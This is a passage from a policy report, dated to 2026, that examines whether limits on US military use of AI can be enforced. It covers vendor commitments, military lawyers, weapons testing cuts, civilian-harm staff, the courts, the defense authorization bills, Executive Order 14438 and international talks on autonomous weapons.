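No systematic study seems to have tracked vendors' promises about military use. The closest is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues. Starting in 2023, AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration on matters such as testing their models and securing them against theft. The researchers turned these into a detailed scoring guide and graded 16 companies on their public disclosures.

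OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did especially badly on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would also get zero. The study also covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether companies were getting better or worse. It is still a useful warning about promises that outsiders can't check. A limit on what soldiers do with a model on a classified network is at least as hard to check as a company's security.

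### Gaps in the record

Ten episodes from six companies is a small sample, and the episodes aren't independent. The 2026 cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all arose from one customer's demand for the same clause, so they may be better evidence about one administration than about vendors in general. The coding is also debatable. Counting Google's older defense contracts as adoption would move its 2025 revision into the "after" group and add support for the premise.

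The contracts are mostly secret, and the government blacked out much of the material that The Intercept obtained. OpenAI says it rejected the wording on "minimal refusal rates". If so, it kept a limit under pressure, and the public learned of this only because the department released what both sides call the wrong document.

The table probably includes too few promises that vendors kept, because broken promises get more publicity. The Intercept found the change to OpenAI's policy within two days, and dozens of outlets repeated the story. A vendor that turns down a bad amendment rarely announces it, and reporters have little to write about when a policy stays the same.

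Secrecy creates the opposite error. A reporter can compare two versions of a public web page, but can't see a military lawyer interpret an old clause more loosely, or a vendor decide not to ask about a suspicious use. None of the loosenings in the table began in either of these ways. That may mean reinterpretation and non-enforcement are rare, or only that outsiders can't detect them.

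## Checks inside government, in Congress and between states

The public can't rely on vendors' promises about work it can't see, but the limits may hold if someone outside the deal can enforce them. The United States employs many people who are supposed to do this. Military lawyers, weapons testers, inspectors general and civilian-harm specialists work for the Department of Defense but don't negotiate its AI contracts. Congress, the courts and foreign governments are further removed from the contracts.

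The contracts may leave two uses open, and both are a fair test of these checks. An intelligence office could score Americans' loyalty from bought data, and a drone run from the cloud could pick its own targets inside an area that an officer has set. Stopping either use requires someone who finds out in time and has the authority to block it.

| Check | Loyalty scores from bought data | Drone that picks its own targets |
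|---|---|---|
| Military lawyers | Might see the plan, but could object only if it broke a rule | Would probably review the weapon, but the commander decides |
| Weapons testers | Would not see it, since a scoring program is not a weapon | Could find its faults if it is on their list, but only report them |
| Civilian-harm staff | Would not see it | Could warn of civilians in the area, if any staff are left |
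| Inspector general | Could find it in classified records, probably afterward | Could investigate a bad strike, but not forbid the next one |
| Courts | Could stop it, if someone could prove the office had scored them | Unlikely to intervene abroad |
| Congress | Could ban it or cut off the money, once members knew | The same |
| Treaties | Would not cover it | None exists yet |

### Military lawyers

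Military lawyers, known as judge advocates, tell commanders whether a planned operation is legal. They often see a plan before anyone carries it out, so they can act earlier than most other checks. But they can object only on legal grounds. Much of the loyalty score may be lawful, so even an honest lawyer might ask for a few changes and approve it. A lawyer has more room to object to the drone, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is vague and a strict reading could hold up the weapon for months.

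How strictly lawyers read such rules probably depends on what happens to those who read them strictly. TAG24's *Hegseth calls for "ruthless" review of US military's legal offices* reports that in 2025 Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, claiming they would be "roadblocks to orders" from the president. In March 2026 he ordered a review of the military's legal offices, which he said had grown bloated over 20 years and kept lawyers away from commanders in the field. He may be right about the bloat, and a lawyer is more useful advising a commander during a strike than duplicating a colleague's memo, but lawyers can't restrain anyone if they never block an order.

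The administration has also moved dozens of military lawyers into temporary jobs as immigration judges and special attorneys. In June, House Republicans removed a limit on this practice from the annual defense bill (Novelly, 2026, *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*). A separate bipartisan provision would direct the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to study how the reassignments affect readiness and morale (Novelly, 2026, *Congress wants answers on Pentagon’s use of military lawyers in civilian jobs*). The services have thousands of lawyers, so losing a few dozen probably matters less than the example set by the firings.

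In July Brig. Gen. Eric Widmar, the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that he would retire nearly a year before his term ended, citing personal reasons. Current and former senior officials saw a worrying pattern, according to *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026), but there is no public evidence that anyone pushed him out.

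### Weapons testers

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the tests that show whether new weapons work, so it is the office most likely to discover that a drone mistakes farm vehicles for missile launchers. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. It was back up to 45 by September, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some of the 126 posts were already vacant, since the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff just before the order.

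Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year (Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025)). In November 2025 he described his wider policy: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is a real tradeoff, since a weapon that arrives two years late protects nobody in the meantime. The tradeoff is worse for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because any fault the testers miss turns up during an operation.

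The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or finished testing. Even with the shorter list, there are now nearly four programs for each civilian post, up from about two. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff said that they had to cover areas they didn't know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with unrecorded faults. The report identifies this as a risk but doesn't name a weapon that reached troops with such faults.

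The drone might not be on the list. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier", a fast track that skips some of the usual purchasing steps. Its staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid legally required tests. They had also lost some of the secure workspace they need for classified programs. In a letter to Congress, GAO asked whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee fast-track and classified programs. Even with that duty, the office might miss a new AI model installed on an old drone if the department treated it as a software update.

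In August the office took its reports offline, including some that had been public for years, and readers now need a department identity card to see them. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to assemble a picture of American weaknesses. That fear is reasonable, since AI makes it easy to combine scattered facts. But the law requires the office to post its annual reports online, as Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) points out, and two Democrats in Congress have demanded an explanation.

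### Civilian-harm staff and the inspector general

The department's civilian-harm specialists try to confirm that a target is military. They watch who goes in and out of a building, estimate how many civilians are nearby and may recommend a smaller bomb. There were once more than 150 of these specialists, but about two dozen were left by August 2026, according to *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Bowman, 2026). Hegseth has long complained that lawyers and bureaucrats hold soldiers back with restrictive rules.

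Hegseth polled his commanders on three options for the civilian-protection program: cutting its staff by 65%, keeping a small central office or closing the program. All of them opposed cuts and told him that the program helped them do their jobs. Rose and Allam (2026) revealed the poll in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. Pressure from admirals and generals has since produced a proposal to increase the staff again to about 70 specialists, which Hegseth had not signed by the end of August.

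Software has taken over some of the Pentagon's civilian protection work. Turse (2026) reported the change in July in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which draws on that report, says the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and the team at Central Command from ten to one. Service members now use the AI systems Maven and AskSage to assess where civilians are.

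This removes some of the independence that made the specialists useful. If Maven helps pick a target and then helps judge whether civilians are near it, one outdated map can cause errors in both steps. A person who watches children arrive at a building each morning would notice that the map was wrong.

Unlike the limits in most AI contracts, the civilian-harm program is backed by statute. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the center. A year later, the department's inspector general found that officials had begun winding the program down anyway. Meetings had stopped, staff had left or moved, and some of the funding had stopped, although nobody had formally decided the program's future. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) describes a hearing at which Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat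 on the House Armed Services Committee, told Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, "You are in violation of the law right now." Driscoll accepted that the law applied and blamed some of the disruption on a reorganization.

The Defense Department's inspector general can read classified files and interview staff, so the office could discover a loyalty-scoring program that no journalist would hear about. But it can't order anyone to stop. The defense secretary can block some of its investigations on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. President Trump fired the department's previous inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen at other agencies, but the office still went on to publish the civilian-harm findings.

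### Courts

A judge can order the government to stop, but only if someone with a right to sue brings a case. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages. A challenge to the bulk collection of phone records got further two years later, largely because a leaked court order had named the plaintiffs' phone company. Someone with a low loyalty score would probably never learn of it, so they would need a similar leak to sue.

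Courts are even less likely to stop the drone if it is used abroad. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed a suit by the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American in Yemen who was reportedly on a government kill list, partly because the judge thought such decisions belonged to the elected branches. A drone strike killed al-Awlaki the next year. Vendors can get into court much more easily, as Anthropic did, but they sue to protect their own rights.

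### What the defense bill would change

Congress passes a defense authorization bill almost every year, so that bill is the most likely place for limits on military AI. The House passed its version for fiscal 2027 on July 22. The Senate committee had approved a different version in June, but a vote to begin debate failed 50–46 on July 14 because it needed 60 votes. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer cited the war with Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

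The House bill would set up a program to track and fix AI problems across the department, from development to use, and a framework for approving and deploying new models faster (MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The Senate bill would authorize a separate command for autonomous systems and direct the department to build a shared system for AI agents (MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). Neither article mentions a ban on fully autonomous weapons or a limit on analyzing Americans' data. Bills this long could contain narrower restrictions, but their headline AI provisions mostly encourage the department to use more AI.

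The House's incident program could still help with the drone. It should record a strike on the wrong vehicle, and officials who saw a pattern of such strikes might ground the weapon. It would help less with the loyalty score, because software that scores people as officials intended has not malfunctioned. The department would also be recording its own mistakes, so the program's usefulness would depend largely on whether anyone outside could read the records.

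Both bills would make "government purpose rights" the default in vendor contracts (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). These rights generally let the government use a supplier's technical data for its own purposes. Field presents them as part of a push to let the military repair its own equipment, and it isn't clear how far they would apply to AI models. If they did apply, they would strengthen the department's position against its vendors without restraining either side.

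The House and Senate had not agreed on a final text by the start of December. *Defense Readout* (2026), a mid-November briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists the autonomous command among the unresolved differences. Members of both parties were also trying to add limits on selling AI chips to China. If no final text passes by January 3, 2027, both bills expire and the next Congress starts again.

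Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require AI companies to report safety incidents. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it to expand that duty, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described them. A reporting duty is a weak check on military use because companies can't report what they can't see. Anthropic, for example, could have reported nothing about how the military used Claude Gov. OpenAI runs its own filters, so it might have more to report if secrecy rules allowed it.

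### A new majority and an order to contractors

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. By December 1 they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. From January 3 they will chair the committees and be able to issue subpoenas, including for the eight classified-network contracts that Warren requested from Hegseth in July but had no power to obtain.

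Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has said that oversight will come first. He plans to bring back a subcommittee for investigations, and his topics include contracts with private companies. Lau and colleagues also list federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools among the Democrats' targets. Congressional oversight is the most promising way to discover the loyalty score because some members and staff can see classified programs, although they still have to know what to ask for.

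On November 20 President Trump signed an order that could slow congressional inquiries. The White House's *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026), or Executive Order 14438, applies to every federal contractor and subcontractor. A company must immediately tell the White House and its contracting agency about any "congressional request respecting the contractors' communications or work with the executive branch". It must also "abide by any instructions" to withhold communications that either the White House or the agency considers privileged. If a company doesn't comply, agencies are to consider ending its contracts or barring it from new ones. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) sets out these terms and notes that they cover requests Congress had already made.

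The White House argues that officials can't work closely with contractors if they fear that confidential information will reach Congress. Agencies would then share less and the work would suffer, according to the passages quoted in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. Presidents of both parties have used executive privilege to protect frank advice, and an official discussing war plans with an engineer has good reason to want discretion. But the armed services and intelligence committees already handle classified material. Tillipman told FedScoop that the order is "clearly unconstitutional".

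Even if courts uphold the order, it doesn't make all of a contractor's business records privileged or protect a company that defies Congress from a contempt charge, as Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026) explains. It would be hard to argue that a signed contract is confidential advice, so the text of the eight agreements should be easier to obtain than the emails behind them.

Delay may be the larger problem. The order sets no deadline for the White House to answer a contractor, and the new majority is guaranteed only two years. The House first subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel Donald McGahn in April 2019 and didn't get to question him until June 2021. Vendors also know what happened to Anthropic, so many of them will wait for permission even if their lawyers think they don't need it. Integrators would also watch their subcontractors, because the order makes prime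 contractors responsible for the companies under them. Federal agencies face a similar restriction and need White House approval before agreeing to appear before Congress, according to CBS News' *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House*.

Employees can still go to Congress on their own. Federal law protects contractors' staff who report violations of law or abuses of authority related to a contract, and the order does not change that law. But the protection does not apply to intelligence agencies, according to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). An OpenAI engineer posted to a combatant command who saw the drone hit the wrong people could probably tell a committee without losing her job if she followed the rules for classified material. An engineer who helped an intelligence agency build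 the loyalty score would not have that protection.

### Whether a statute would hold

Skeptics can object that a statute is hardly better than a contract clause, because Congress takes years to pass a law, a later Congress can repeal it, and government lawyers can read it narrowly.

The vote counts support the complaint about speed. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Even overcoming a filibuster takes four more senators than they have. Congress will therefore probably have to attach any limit on AI surveillance to a bill the president wants, such as the next defense authorization.

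A limit is harder to remove once it becomes law, because repealing a law faces the same obstacles as passing one. An official can drop a contract clause with only the vendor's agreement. Hegseth could cut the civilian-harm staff on his own authority, but repealing the law behind the program required Congress. A year after the department asked for repeal, a Republican Congress had not repealed it. His order to the testing office likewise targeted functions that no statute required.

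Narrow readings of a law are harder to prevent, though careful drafting helps. A ban on "AI mass surveillance" would invite arguments about what each of those words covers. A rule barring agencies from building files on Americans from purchased data without a court order would leave less room for dispute and wouldn't become outdated when new AI models were released.

The civilian-harm program shows that officials may not follow a statute. But the law gave the inspector general a standard to measure the department against, and it gave Smith a more specific objection than his own disapproval. Congress could penalize noncompliance by withholding money. The stopgap law that funds the department until December 11 prevents most new programs from starting, regardless of Hegseth's views. A ban on spending on one kind of weapon or database works the same way, although Congress usually has to renew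 it every year and officials may hide the spending under another heading.

### Rules between states

On November 21 governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed, after 13 years of discussion, to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

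Even a binding treaty would apply to the United States only if it joined, which normally takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Compliance would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking whether a drone waits for a human's approval, and an army could change the software after the inspection. A treaty could still make allies reluctant to share bases or intelligence for a weapon it banned. It would not affect the loyalty score, because a government's files on its own residents are not weapons.

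The United States and China have said less, and less formally. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

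The wording would matter if it were put in writing. Taken literally, China's phrase is stricter than US policy, which avoids committing to human control. Bessent's version is much weaker, since an officer who drew a line around a valley and sent a drone into it would arguably count as involved.
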